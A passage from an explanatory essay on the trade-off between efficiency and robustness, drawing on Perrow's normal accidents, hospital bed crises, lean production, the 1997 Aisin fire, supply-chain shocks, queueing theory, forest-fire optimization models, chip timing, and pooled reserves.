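Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of the reactor core melted. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before. The fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of these alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. Perrow calls this a system accident, in which several small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards.

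Perrow thinks the risk of such accidents depends on two things. One is interactive complexity, or how readily parts affect each other in unplanned ways. It is high where parts sit close together, share connections, feed back into each other or can be monitored only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line is what he calls linear, because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. Silent reliance adds to complexity, since each unrecorded dependence is an interaction that the owners haven't planned for.

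The other is coupling, which Perrow describes by six properties.

| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Work can't wait | Work can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Can change |
| Methods | Only one reaches the goal | Alternatives exist |
| Supplies, equipment and staff | Little slack | Some slack |
| Buffers and backups | Only what designers built in | Others happen to be available |
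| Substitutes | Few, and designed in | Others happen to be available |

Most of these rows describe some form of slack, and the last two matter most here. In a loosely coupled system, people in trouble can fall back on buffers and substitutes that nobody planned. A team looking for savings is likely to remove these, because the reason to keep them isn't in any design document.

A system can have either property without the other. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because people can understand what has failed but can't stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or postpone a decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that accidents in such systems are rare but eventually inevitable, and that society should abandon or redesign the ones that could kill hundreds of people at once.

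High-reliability researchers, who studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, dispute this. *It's time to step it up*, an article on safety investigations in healthcare, lists some of their explanations, such as overlapping skills and responsibilities, and room for testing and training. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, answer that these organizations weren't tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters, and in peacetime a carrier can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. Overlapping skills are also a form of redundancy, and on this reading the organizations' safety record is evidence for keeping slack.

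Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism. They agree with him that extra safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But redundancy is only one remedy, and engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or loosen the coupling.

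Perrow concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which all followed his 1984 book, were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. When the date changed to 2000, many computers failed but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. His claim that system accidents are inevitable is also hard to test, because a believer can always say that a safe plant hasn't run long enough. The list of properties is more useful, because an engineer can check a system against it before and after a cut.

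### How a hospital goes solid

Coupling can change within an industry, although Perrow's chart of whole industries makes it look fixed. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of his book, treats hospitals as tightly coupled, while *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes them as usually loosely coupled. Each unit has its own staff and some freedom to make its own decisions, and if intensive care is full, the emergency room or the recovery room can care for a new patient temporarily. When every unit is full, the hospital becomes tightly coupled.

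The term "going solid" comes from nuclear power slang. A steam boiler is manageable while it holds both steam and water, because steam compresses and absorbs changes in pressure. When water fills the boiler completely, it "goes solid", and its behavior changes suddenly because the cushion of steam is gone, even though the boiler's design is the same.

Cook and Rasmussen's main case is from a large hospital in a US city:

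1. Surgeons had nearly finished a routine operation on patient A, but the recovery room had no place for A.
2. Patient B was in one of those places and should already have gone to intensive care, which was full.
3. Patient C was in an intensive care bed and was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward was full too.
4. Patient D was in a ward bed and was ready to go home, but was waiting for a relative to come with transport.

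A late relative was therefore keeping a patient in the operating room. One free place in the recovery room, intensive care or the ward would have prevented this. So each unit could safely fill its last bed as long as another unit kept one free, but a unit could not tell from its own occupancy figures when it had the only free bed left.

In another case, staff cancelled an operation after anaesthetizing the patient. No intensive care bed would be free afterwards because a patient who was due to move out had become worse. Staff had started the operation because it had become routine to begin surgery expecting that a bed would become free. That habit had probably done no harm when the hospital was loosely coupled.

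The first hospital stayed solid for about five weeks. Senior managers began deciding on individual beds and transfers, and the hospital created a new nursing post to coordinate them. When a hospital is solid, staff also have reason to hide what slack they have, which helps their own unit but keeps the whole hospital full. Cook and Rasmussen describe units that report an empty bed as still being cleaned, and doctors who keep a patient in intensive care a little longer to save the bed for their next surgical patient.

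Filling a hospital can improve its finances by spreading fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen say that going solid makes accidents more likely, and harder to foresee and recover from, though it doesn't directly cause them. They base this on cases and on Rasmussen's model of drift toward the safety boundary, and give no accident rates for full and less full hospitals. The cases do establish the mechanism, in which filling the beds is enough to couple the units, without new equipment or a decision to connect them.

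### How lean production works

Lean manufacturing deliberately removes buffers, which hospitals usually lose as a side effect of becoming more efficient. Taiichi Ohno, an engineer at Toyota, developed it from the 1940s onward. It rests on the idea that stock is costly partly because it hides problems.

Suppose a welding station makes brackets for an assembly station, which uses one a minute, and 100 finished brackets are waiting between them. A clamp slips, and the brackets start coming out crooked. Assembly uses up the 100 good ones before it discovers the fault, which takes 100 minutes, and by then welding has made about 100 bad brackets. With only 20 waiting, assembly discovers the fault after 20 minutes, and there are about 20 to throw away.

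Stock hides breakdowns in the same way. If the welding machine jams for half an hour every day, a stock of 100 brackets is enough to keep assembly running, and nobody complains. With 20, assembly stops for ten minutes every day until someone repairs the machine. Hopp (2004), in *To Pull or Not to Pull*, makes the usual comparison between reducing stock and lowering the water in a river until the rocks show.

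Factories control the amount of stock with kanban, a system of cards:

1. Every full box of parts carries a card.
2. When the next station takes a box, the card goes back to the station that made it.
3. A station may make another box only if it has a returned card.

With five cards and 20 brackets per box, there can be at most 100 brackets between the two stations. If every box is full, welding has to stop, even if the welder has nothing else to do. A manager can take away one card to lower the limit to 80, see what goes wrong, have it fixed, and then take away another.

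Toyota combined this with a rule that a machine or worker stops the line when something is wrong. Toyota still describes the two practices as the pillars of its production system. The tight coupling is intentional, because together the practices turn a small fault into a visible stoppage that someone has to deal with at once.

Toyota (1973), a training handbook, shows how managers decided what to cut. Workers store a part in boxes of 50 and start a new batch when two boxes are left. If one of those two boxes is always still full when the new batch is ready, the handbook counts it as unnecessary and tells the reader to remove it. It also calls a machine that stands idle for half the day "freeloading".

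This rule works well for frequent problems, because a few weeks of watching will show whether the second box is ever needed. It fails for rare ones, because a box that protects against a fire at a supplier also stays full month after month and looks unneeded. A 90-day trial could miss the failover in the server example for the same reason.

Lean's defenders reply that the method replaces stock with speed. A factory that needs three hours to change the tools in a large press will make a large batch of one panel before switching to the next, and it has to store the batch. According to Hopp, Toyota needed two to three hours for such changes in 1945, 15 minutes in 1962 and as little as 3 minutes on some presses by 1971. A press that can switch in three minutes can make a missing panel almost on demand, which makes much of the stored stock unnecessary.

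Hopp therefore defines lean production as minimizing the cost of buffering against variation, so a lean factory can still keep any buffer that is worth its cost. He also reports a 1983 simulation study which concluded that kanban would not succeed in the United States unless factories also made many other changes. A company that copies only the low stock gets the tight coupling without the quick repairs that make it workable.

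### The Aisin fire

Before dawn on Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the production lines for a brake valve at an Aisin Seiki factory in Kariya, Japan. Aisin Seiki was one of Toyota's closest suppliers. Nearly every Toyota needed the valve, which controlled the pressure on the rear brakes and helped prevent skidding. It was about the size of a pack of cigarettes and cost between 770 and 1,400 yen.

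Toyota had at least two suppliers for most parts. But Aisin made 99% of these valves because its quality was high and its price low (Reitman, 1997, *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant*). Most Toyota plants held enough valves for four hours of production. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) puts the stock at two or three days' worth, perhaps because it includes valves elsewhere in the supply chain.

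On Monday, Toyota announced that 20 of the group's 30 assembly lines would stop, and on Tuesday and Wednesday nearly all of them were idle. Hundreds of suppliers of other parts also stopped. Nothing was wrong with their own factories, but they had nobody to deliver to.

Toyota estimated that getting new machines would take six months, and that repairing even a few of the old ones enough for partial production would take more than two weeks. Aisin therefore sent its drawings to anyone who might be able to help. Sixty-two firms, including Toyota itself, agreed to make valves. Most had never made this part, and they had to use general-purpose machines because the fire had ruined Aisin's specialized ones. Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier to Aisin with 320 employees, finished the first prototype on Monday. Denso, a much larger supplier, moved some of its own work to other companies to free about 40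 machines. Brother, which made sewing machines, put about 500 hours of work into adapting a milling machine that then made 40 valves a day.

About 1,000 usable valves arrived late on Wednesday, 3,000 on Thursday and 5,000 on Friday. Aisin had been making 32,500 a day. The Japan Times' *Toyota plants back in operation* (1997) reported all assembly lines running again on Friday 7 February, though according to Nishiguchi and Beaudet the plants that reopened that day ran only one shift. By the following Monday, the group was building 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, close to the 15,500 it had planned.

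Nishiguchi and Beaudet put Toyota's lost output at about 70,000 vehicles. Overtime later made up most of it, but they still expected a loss of 20 to 30 billion yen. Toyota also paid its direct suppliers more than 15 billion yen, which many saw as a reward for helping.

### Missing stock or a single source

Low stock and a single source both contributed to the shutdown. The length of a stoppage is roughly the time until replacement parts arrive minus the time the stock lasts. How long the parts take to arrive depends on whether anyone else can make them, and how soon.

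Aisin's other customers held different amounts of valve stock. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, the version of the same study published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that Mitsubishi had about two days' worth and closed some lines. Isuzu had five days' worth and Suzuki three or four, and the fire didn't affect them. They could also switch to models that used other valves, so stock doesn't explain the whole difference.

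By a rough calculation, more stock of this valve would have been cheap. Five more working days' worth would have been about 162,500 valves, or some 160 million yen at 1,000 yen each. That is less than 1% of the loss that Nishiguchi and Beaudet expected, and the extra stock would have covered most of the gap before the replacement valves came. But nobody knew beforehand which part's supply would fail. Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that a reserve of every part would cost too much, because a vehicle has more than 30,000 of them. Even for this valve, Toyota would have needed enough of each of over 100 types.

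If nobody else had been able to make the valve, a week's stock would only have delayed the shutdown by a week. A second supplier has to be able to increase production quickly to be useful. Nisshin Kogyo, which made the other 1%, increased production by 30% during the crisis, but that would have brought it to only 1.3% of what Toyota needed.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet disagree with critics who blamed just-in-time production. They think years of working with little stock made the recovery possible by teaching these companies to solve problems fast and help one another. Toyota's managers agreed. "We relearned that our system works," one of them, Kosuke Ikebuchi, told Reitman.

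The speed of the recovery is strong evidence that flexible capacity can partly replace stock. It is weaker evidence that lean production created the flexibility. Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed managers at six companies that had taken part, but had no similar fire at a less lean group of companies for comparison. The suppliers also had a pressing reason to help, because many were losing millions of yen each day that Toyota stayed shut. And the rescue used a lot of slack, including general-purpose machines, office staff who could work in the factory, and toolmakers willing to put off other customers. Toyota had relied on reserves that belonged to other companies and did not appear in its own stock figures.

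Toyota knew that it depended on Aisin. Its head of production control called the dependence a calculated risk, although the company admitted that it hadn't accounted for fire. The case therefore illustrates tight coupling more clearly than silent reliance. It also wasn't a system accident in Perrow's sense, because an assembly line is linear and everybody understood at once why it had stopped.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet mention unconfirmed reports that Toyota kept buying the valve almost entirely from Aisin. But Toyota started reducing the number of variants, which makes it easier for one factory to stand in for another. Somic, the only maker of Toyota's steering linkages, began reorganizing so it could move production to another site after a disaster.

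A second source would have helped more in some later stoppages than in others. In 2016 an explosion hit Advics, an Aisin subsidiary that makes brakes, and Toyota halted 14 lines in Japan. In *Toyota halts output at 14 domestic production lines after explosion at supplier*, S&P Global expected a short interruption because Advics had other plants nearby. The same year, an earthquake stopped an Aisin plant on the island of Kyushu, and borrowed capacity again took the place of stock. S&P Global reported that Aisin was moving its usable machines and moulds into other companies' factories there and importing emergency supplies from China and Mexico.

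In February 2022, a cyberattack on the supplier Kojima Industries led Toyota to stop all 14 of its Japanese plants. The shutdown lasted one day, according to Toyota Times' *Deepening Ties in Difficult Times* (2023). This comes closest to a pure shortage of stock, since even a small reserve can cover a one-day gap if the plants can still track their parts without the supplier's computers. In 2023, an explosion at Chuo Spring, which makes engine and valve springs, stopped all five lines of Toyota Auto Body (Claims Journal, 2023). Toyota has evidently continued to accept such interruptions as a drawback of the system.

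### The 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 damaged thousands of companies in northeastern Japan at the same time, which let economists measure how far losses spread.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records from a credit-reporting agency that covered about half of all Japanese firms and named each firm's suppliers and customers. They mapped every firm to see which ones the disaster had hit directly. Then they sorted the others by their distance from those firms in the supply network, with direct customers one step away, customers' customers two steps away, and so on, and compared how much sales grew at nearer and more distant firms in the following year.

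| Relation to a firm in the disaster area | Change in sales growth |
|---|---|
| Customer | −3.8 percentage points |
| Customer's customer | −2.8 |
| Supplier | −3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | −2.1 |

The losses shrank with distance, but a firm could still lose sales because of damage at a company it had no dealings with and might never have heard of. Companies usually know their own suppliers better than their suppliers' suppliers, so their reliance on these indirect suppliers is more likely to be silent.

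Carvalho and colleagues put these links into a model of the economy to estimate the cost to the whole country. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, but in the model the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without any links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the modeled loss was 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the damage. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions about how easily firms can replace one input with another, while the changes in sales come more directly from the records.

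The study has no data on how much stock each firm held, so it can't show how much of the spread came from lean production. It does show that larger stocks could have prevented only part of the spread. They would have helped customers that ran out of parts, but they would not have replaced the orders that suppliers lost when their customers were destroyed. The effect on suppliers was almost as large as the effect on customers.

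The customers' ability to switch suppliers probably mattered a great deal. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) argues that losing a supplier disrupts production only if the buyer can't find a replacement, and that replacements are harder to find for more specialized inputs. Carvalho and colleagues cite a US study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which similarly found that a shock to one supplier also hurt its customers' other suppliers, but only when the damaged supplier's product was hard to replace.

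The car industry is probably still vulnerable to an earthquake like the one in 2011. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) applied a shock modelled on that earthquake to the industry's supply network of the early 2020s, which includes 9,330 Japanese firms. Each Japanese firm's chance of failing depended on how strongly the ground had shaken in its prefecture. The disruption reached 1,253 firms outside the region where the shock began, and some critical input failed in nearly every run. The simulation can't test how companies would improvise in a real emergency, and improvisation was decisive after the Aisin fire.

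### Chips

After 2011, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold between two and six months' worth of computer chips, depending on how long each took to deliver, but left ordinary parts on just-in-time delivery. Chips take months to make, and few factories can produce a given design, so nobody can improvise a replacement in a week as the valve makers had done.

The exception helped Toyota during the worldwide chip shortage that began in late 2020. In early 2021, Volkswagen, Ford and General Motors cut production for lack of chips, while Toyota continued with little disruption. But the shortage outlasted the stock. In August 2021, Toyota announced that it would build about 40% fewer cars in September than planned, because of the chip shortage and Covid outbreaks at suppliers in Southeast Asia. A second supplier would have been of limited use, because buyers around the world were competing for the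 same chip factories.

The disruption at Nexperia in late 2025 had a different cause. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that cars use in large numbers. It produced most of its silicon wafers in Europe and sent most of them to China, where its factory cut and packaged them. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at the company. A few days later, China stopped exports from the Chinese factory. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and reduced production in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers warned that they might have to stop too. The pressure eased in November, when China began to allow some shipments again.

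No factory had burned down, and other companies made similar chips. But carmakers and their suppliers have to test and approve a replacement before using it, which can take months, and their stocks were too small to last that long. More stock would have kept the lines running for longer, but the underlying weakness was that so many chips had to pass through one company's factory in one country. A carmaker that bought from several parts suppliers could still depend on that factory through all of them, and could not have seen this from its own list of suppliers.

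## The trade-off between efficiency and robustness

A system is efficient if it does its normal work with few resources, and robust if it keeps working when something unusual happens. Improving one has to reduce the other only when there is no waste left to remove and no better design available. The carmakers saved money on stock for years and then lost production when chips ran short, but this doesn't prove that they had to choose between efficiency and robustness. The trade-off is easiest to see in waiting lines, where it is easy to calculate.

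### Waiting lines

Mathematicians call the simplest model of a queue M/M/1. It has one server, and jobs arrive at random at a steady average rate. The time each job takes is also random. (Both the gaps between arrivals and the service times follow exponential distributions.) Let r be the server's utilization, the share of the time it is busy. On average a new job finds r/(1 − r) jobs ahead of it, including the one in progress. Each of them needs one average service time to finish, even the one in progress, because in this model the time already spent on a job doesn't affect how much longer it will take. The mean wait, measured in service times, is therefore

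r / (1 − r).

The wait is 4 service times at 80% utilization, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Raising utilization from 80% to 90% gets an eighth more work out of the same machine but more than doubles the wait.

A surge in demand also causes much longer delays at the busier server. If demand rises by 10% and stays there, a server at 80% utilization goes to 88%, and its mean wait rises from 4 service times to about 7. A server at 90% goes to 99%, and its mean wait rises from 9 to 99. A server at 95% can't keep up, so its line grows without limit.

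### Stock, capacity and time

Hopp and his co-author Mark Spearman extended this reasoning from queues to whole factories. A factory would need no reserves if every customer arrived the moment a part was finished. But real supply and demand vary, and in Lean Blog's *Factory Physics Explained* (2007), Spearman says that only inventory, time and capacity can absorb the mismatch.

If a print shop receives 0.9 jobs a minute and needs a minute for each, its customers wait 9 minutes on average. The shop can shorten the wait by adding capacity. A machine that is 12.5% faster would cut utilization from 90% to 80% and the wait to about 3.6 minutes. The shop can also keep stock by printing popular items in advance. If it does neither, its customers will still wait 9 minutes on average.

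Cutting one buffer therefore puts more load on the other two, unless the variation itself shrinks. This is why lean factories worked hard to reduce breakdowns and speed up tool changes while they cut stock. According to *Inventory-Time Buffers vs. Capacity Buffers Tradeoff in Project Production Systems*, variability will probably lead to excess stock and delays if nobody designs the buffers in.

One of the principles that Hopp and Spearman call laws is that more variability always makes a production system perform worse. *An Examination of Some Factory Physics Principles* (Chen and Ye, 2015) confirms that most of the laws hold for M/M/1 queues and simple lines of such queues, but it also gives counterexamples. Suppose jobs arrive exactly two minutes apart. One machine takes anything from half a minute to a minute and a half per job, so no job ever waits. Another almost always takes 0.99 minutes,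 but about once in 200 jobs it takes three, and the next job has to wait. Both machines average one minute, and the second causes waiting even though it has only about a quarter of the first's variance. Variation does harm only when it exceeds the slack, and variance is a poor guide to whether it will.

In another of their examples, jobs arrive about once a minute and go through five steps, visiting station 1, then 2, then 3 twice, then 1 again. Station 1 gives priority to jobs on their last step, and station 3 to jobs on their first visit.

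| Step | Station | Minutes, slow version | Minutes, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the slow version, the stations are busy 80%, 90% and 80% of the time, and the network keeps up with arrivals. In the fast version, they should be busy only 70%, 10% and 70% of the time, but the backlog grows forever. A fast station 2 sends jobs to station 3 in a burst. Station 3 finishes all their first visits before it sends anything onward, then quickly sends the whole batch back to station 1. There the batch holds up new arrivals, which leaves station 3 with nothing to do. The two 0.6-minute steps therefore take turns instead of running at the same time, so together they need 1.2 minutes per job, while a new job arrives every minute.

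The slow station, which Chen and Ye describe as a regulator, had been spacing the jobs out. Its owners could make it nine times faster and record an excellent result for the station while bringing down the network. Different priority rules might prevent this, though Chen and Ye expect similar examples to exist under ordinary first-come, first-served rules.

### A forest planted for the expected fires

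The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed that optimization itself produces systems that are very robust in some ways and very fragile in others. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, explain the idea with a toy forest:

1. The forest is a square grid, and each cell holds a tree or stays empty.
2. One spark lands on the grid. Some cells are much likelier to be hit than others, and the planter knows the odds.
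3. If the spark hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells.
4. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark could land.

If the planter scatters trees at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they cover roughly 59% of the grid. Beyond that, most of the trees form one connected mass, so a single spark can burn nearly all of them and the yield falls toward zero. A planter who adds trees one at a time, always in the cell that most raises the expected yield, does far better. Carlson and Doyle got yields above 0.9 with this method on a 32 by 32 grid. The empty cells form firebreaks, which are closer together where sparks are more common.

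A smaller example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees. Firebreaks divide one corner into ten patches of 20 trees, and the other 800 trees form a single patch. The corner gets 99% of the sparks, spread evenly over its patches.

| Layout | Average loss with the expected sparks | Average loss if sparks fall evenly on all trees |
|---|---|---|
| Ten patches of 20, one of 800 | 28 trees | 644 trees |
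| Eleven equal patches | 91 trees | 91 trees |

The tuned layout loses less than a third as many trees as the equal layout when sparks fall as expected, but seven times as many when they don't. It is also sensitive to small flaws. If one tree grows in the firebreak between a small patch and the big one, the average loss under the expected sparks rises from 28 trees to about 107.

In Carlson and Doyle's model, one planter manages the entire forest. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) instead gives the decisions to many self-interested players. Suppose the gap in the small example belongs to the owner of the small patch. Planting a tree there gains that owner one tree and raises their own expected loss by only about 0.3 trees, but it raises the expected loss of the big patch's owner by 79 trees. The gap is worth almost nothing to the person who can fill it. The big patch's owner could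 leave a new gap on their own side, but only after noticing that the old one is gone.

Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, let such forests compete in a simulation. They started with 1,000 random grids, half of them "hares" and half "tortoises". The simulation scored hares on their yield after a single spark and tortoises on their average yield over every possible spark. Each generation, the grids produced slightly altered copies of themselves, and the lowest-yielding grids died. Any grid whose yield fell below 0.4 died at once, but a protected niche always kept the best 50 of each kind.

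Over time, the hares lost the firebreaks in the corner where sparks were rare. They could then hold more trees, so they outcompeted the tortoises and filled nearly all the places outside the niches. Eventually a spark hit that corner and cut the hares back to their protected 50. The tortoises spread into the empty space, the hares slowly squeezed them out again, and the cycle repeated. In runs without niches, one kind took over early by luck, and if it was the hares, they all eventually died. A short trial of the server cut misleads in the same way, but competition adds a further problem, because the forests that kept their protection had mostly disappeared before anything showed that the protection was needed.

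### Criticism of highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle suggest that many real systems, including highways, the internet, power grids, living cells and the software behind the Ariane 5 crash, share the features of their forest model. They also say that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". There are several objections to treating it as proof that efficient systems must be fragile.

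A planter who maximizes average yield doesn't care whether the losses come from many small fires or one huge one. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) calculated that the best patch size for such a planter shrinks with the two-thirds power of the spark rate, so land that is eight times as likely to catch fire gets patches a quarter as large. Land that rarely catches fire gets enormous patches, so disastrous fires happen far more often than most people would expect, even if the planter makes no mistakes.

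They then made the planter averse to large losses. On one of their scales, the penalty for losing half the forest is twice that for losing nothing, while losing 90% carries ten times the penalty and losing all of it carries an infinite one. With stronger versions of this scale on a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 when the aversion was very strong. Large fires became much rarer and total losses disappeared. Much of the fragility therefore came from the choice of goal, and removing it lowered the average yield by less than two percentage points. *Optimal design with uncertainties* (2026) reports a similar shift in a numerical design problem with a random input, where guarding against extreme cases produced more conservative designs than optimizing the average.

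Newman and colleagues expected the cautious forest to also be more robust to gaps in the firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. They warned that caution could reduce performance more in other models.

Another objection is that a power law doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. Carlson and Doyle's fires follow a power law, in which large fires are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve, and so do many real disasters. But *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists highly optimized tolerance as only one of several mechanisms that lead to such distributions. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to get theirs. The model's fire sizes also don't match those of real forests well. Newman and colleagues calculated that a logarithmic plot of how often fires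 exceed a given size has a slope of −3/2 for the model, while the measured slope for real forest fires is −1/2. Carlson and Doyle considered the power law the least important feature of their model.

They propose that a real system is probably highly optimized if a small rearrangement radically changes its behavior. This test can't distinguish an optimized system from a badly built one. The Ariane 5 software failed because of one unprotected conversion, but its designers had reused old code rather than optimized a design. The forest example shows that optimizing for expected trouble can make a system vulnerable to unexpected trouble. Investigators still have to find out whether this happened in a particular system and what protection would have required.

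### The timing wall

In each tick of a computer chip's clock, signals travel along many paths. Every signal has to arrive before the next tick, and the time left over is the path's timing slack. Wider transistors make a path faster but use more area and power. A path with plenty of slack therefore looks wasteful, so optimization software narrows its transistors and uses the freed area to widen those on the slowest path.

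After optimization, most paths through the circuit are about as slow as the slowest one. On a chart of each path's slack, they cluster in what engineers call a wall. Hathaway, Bai and colleagues (2003) point out in *Parameter variation tolerant method for circuit design optimization*, an IBM patent application, that the software may slow many paths a great deal to speed up the slowest by a tiny amount.

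Bai, Visweswariah and Strenski (2002) explain in *Uncertainty-aware circuit optimization* that a wall of paths at the delay limit may be the best design if the predicted delays are exactly right. The predictions are never exact, because manufacturing varies and the delay models are simplified. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, and the more paths are at the limit, the more likely it is that one of them turns out unusually slow.

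Suppose the software predicts a delay of 1,000 picoseconds for every path in the wall, actual delays vary independently around this figure with a standard deviation of 20 picoseconds, and the clock allows 1,040 picoseconds.

| Paths in the wall | Average delay of the slowest | Standard deviations above the prediction | Chips that meet the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1,031 | 1.5 | 79% |
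| 100 | 1,050 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,065 | 3.2 | almost none |

Every path in the table is as good as every other, and each alone would meet the clock 98% of the time. (The figures assume bell-shaped variation. If the delays rose and fell together, for example because the whole chip ran hot, a thousand paths would behave more like one and the wall would do less harm.)

The chip had relied on most of its signals arriving early. Project schedules have the same weakness. If a release waits for ten tasks and managers have used up the slack in all of them, the release will probably be late even if each task is usually on time.

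The IBM remedy adds a penalty to the software's objective for every path that is close to the limit. The penalty is K·e^(−s/Φ), where s is the gap between a path's slack and the slack of the worst path, so it shrinks quickly as the gap grows. The designers choose a larger Φ when they expect more variation, and keep K small enough that the software doesn't slow the whole chip just to create gaps. In the patent's example, ordinary optimization raised the worst predicted slack from about −45 to 33, while the new method raised it only to about 25. But when Hathaway and colleagues estimated how 10,000 manufactured copies of each design would perform, more copies of the design made with the new method could run at any given clock speed.

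Patil, Yun and colleagues got larger gains with a related method in *A New Method for Design of Robust Digital Circuits*. They added a margin to each component's predicted delay and penalized paths that meet at the same point with similar delays. They then compared circuits of equal area in simulations with random variation.

| Circuit | Delay with ordinary sizing | Delay with robust sizing | Improvement |
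|---|---|---|---|
| First 32-bit adder | 1.06 ns | 0.84 ns | 20.6% |
| Second 32-bit adder | 0.98 ns | 0.81 ns | 17.7% |
| Standard test circuit | 2.20 ns | 1.99 ns | 9.5% |

The robust circuits looked slower in the ordinary predictions but were faster once the delays varied, so making them robust didn't sacrifice speed in use. These results come from simulations, not measured chips, and the improvement depends on how much variation the model assumes.

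### The price of robustness

Protecting a design against uncertainty usually makes it perform less well, and designers need to know by how much. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), the operations researchers Bertsimas and Sim gave a way to calculate this loss. An engineer lists the uncertain quantities in a problem, along with each one's expected value and the furthest it could stray from it. Planning for all of them to go wrong together is safe but sacrifices a lot of performance. The engineer instead chooses a number, Γ, and finds the best plan that still works if any Γ of them reach their worst values at once. The price of robustness is how much worse this plan performs than the best plan that ignores uncertainty.

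For example, suppose 100 jobs share a group of machines. Each is expected to need 10 units of memory but could need anything from 5 to 15.

| Jobs that may peak together (Γ) | Memory needed | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 units | none |
| 30 | 1,150 units | 15% |
| 100 | 1,500 units | 50% |

If the jobs vary independently and are equally likely to need more or less than expected, the chance of running short is at most e^(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of jobs. When Γ is 30, this bound is about 1%. Protecting against the last 1% would take more than twice as much slack as protecting against the rest.

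By this measure, the cautious forest gave up 1.6 percentage points of yield, and the 25 spare servers cost 25 a day. The method gives teams that disagree about a reserve a specific figure to debate. But it works only for uncertainties that somebody has listed, so it can't account for silent reliance.

### Systems that can gain both

A wasteful system can become more efficient and safer at the same time. Google's Autopilot did this with memory, and Patil and colleagues did it within the same area of silicon. Both succeeded because better information let the designers move slack to where it was needed.

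Road networks show how layout affects both efficiency and robustness. Northeastern University's *Study shows cities with bad traffic may be more resilient* describes research that compared commuters' ordinary delays with how well each city's roads absorbed accidents and storms. Some cities with light traffic became severely backed up after a disruption, while some congested ones handled it better. A planner who measures only everyday delay could easily choose the more fragile network. Transport Geography's *Transportation Network Efficiency and Resilience* explains that efficiency favours concentrating money on a few main corridors, while resilience favours spreading it over alternative routes. With more planning and investment, a network can be both efficient and resilient, so the planner gives up money rather than speed to gain robustness.

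For some systems, the trade-off has been proved mathematically. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied networks with linear dynamics, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. They found that no design for a large network can optimize both its robustness to changes in the strength of its connections and its efficiency at tasks such as responding to outside signals and carrying information over long distances. Their result applies to particular measures of robustness and performance, and a real network may be far enough from the limit that its owners can still improve both.

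Whether a gain in efficiency reduces robustness depends on how the team achieved it. If the team found a better layout or learned where the demand really was, the system may be safer than before. If it only removed a reserve, the system is at best as safe as before, and only if the reserve wasn't needed.

### Pooling

Sharing a reserve is one of the most effective ways to gain both efficiency and robustness. Suppose each of several services needs 60 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A service with its own machines might keep 30 extra, or three standard deviations. When independent services share machines, one is often quiet while another is busy, so the standard deviation of their total demand grows only with the square root of the number of services. The reserve they need grows at the same rate.

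| Services | Extra servers if separate | Extra servers if pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 120 | 60 |
| 25 | 750 | 150 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 300 |

A hundred services that pool their spare servers can do without 90% of them and be no more likely to run short than any one service was alone. Pooling works because demand varies independently across the services, so the highs and lows partly cancel in the total, which is all the pool has to cover. The same independence made the timing wall so harmful because a chip has to wait for its slowest path.

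The saving disappears when demands rise together. For n services whose demands have a correlation of ρ with each other, the standard deviation of the total is

10 · √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

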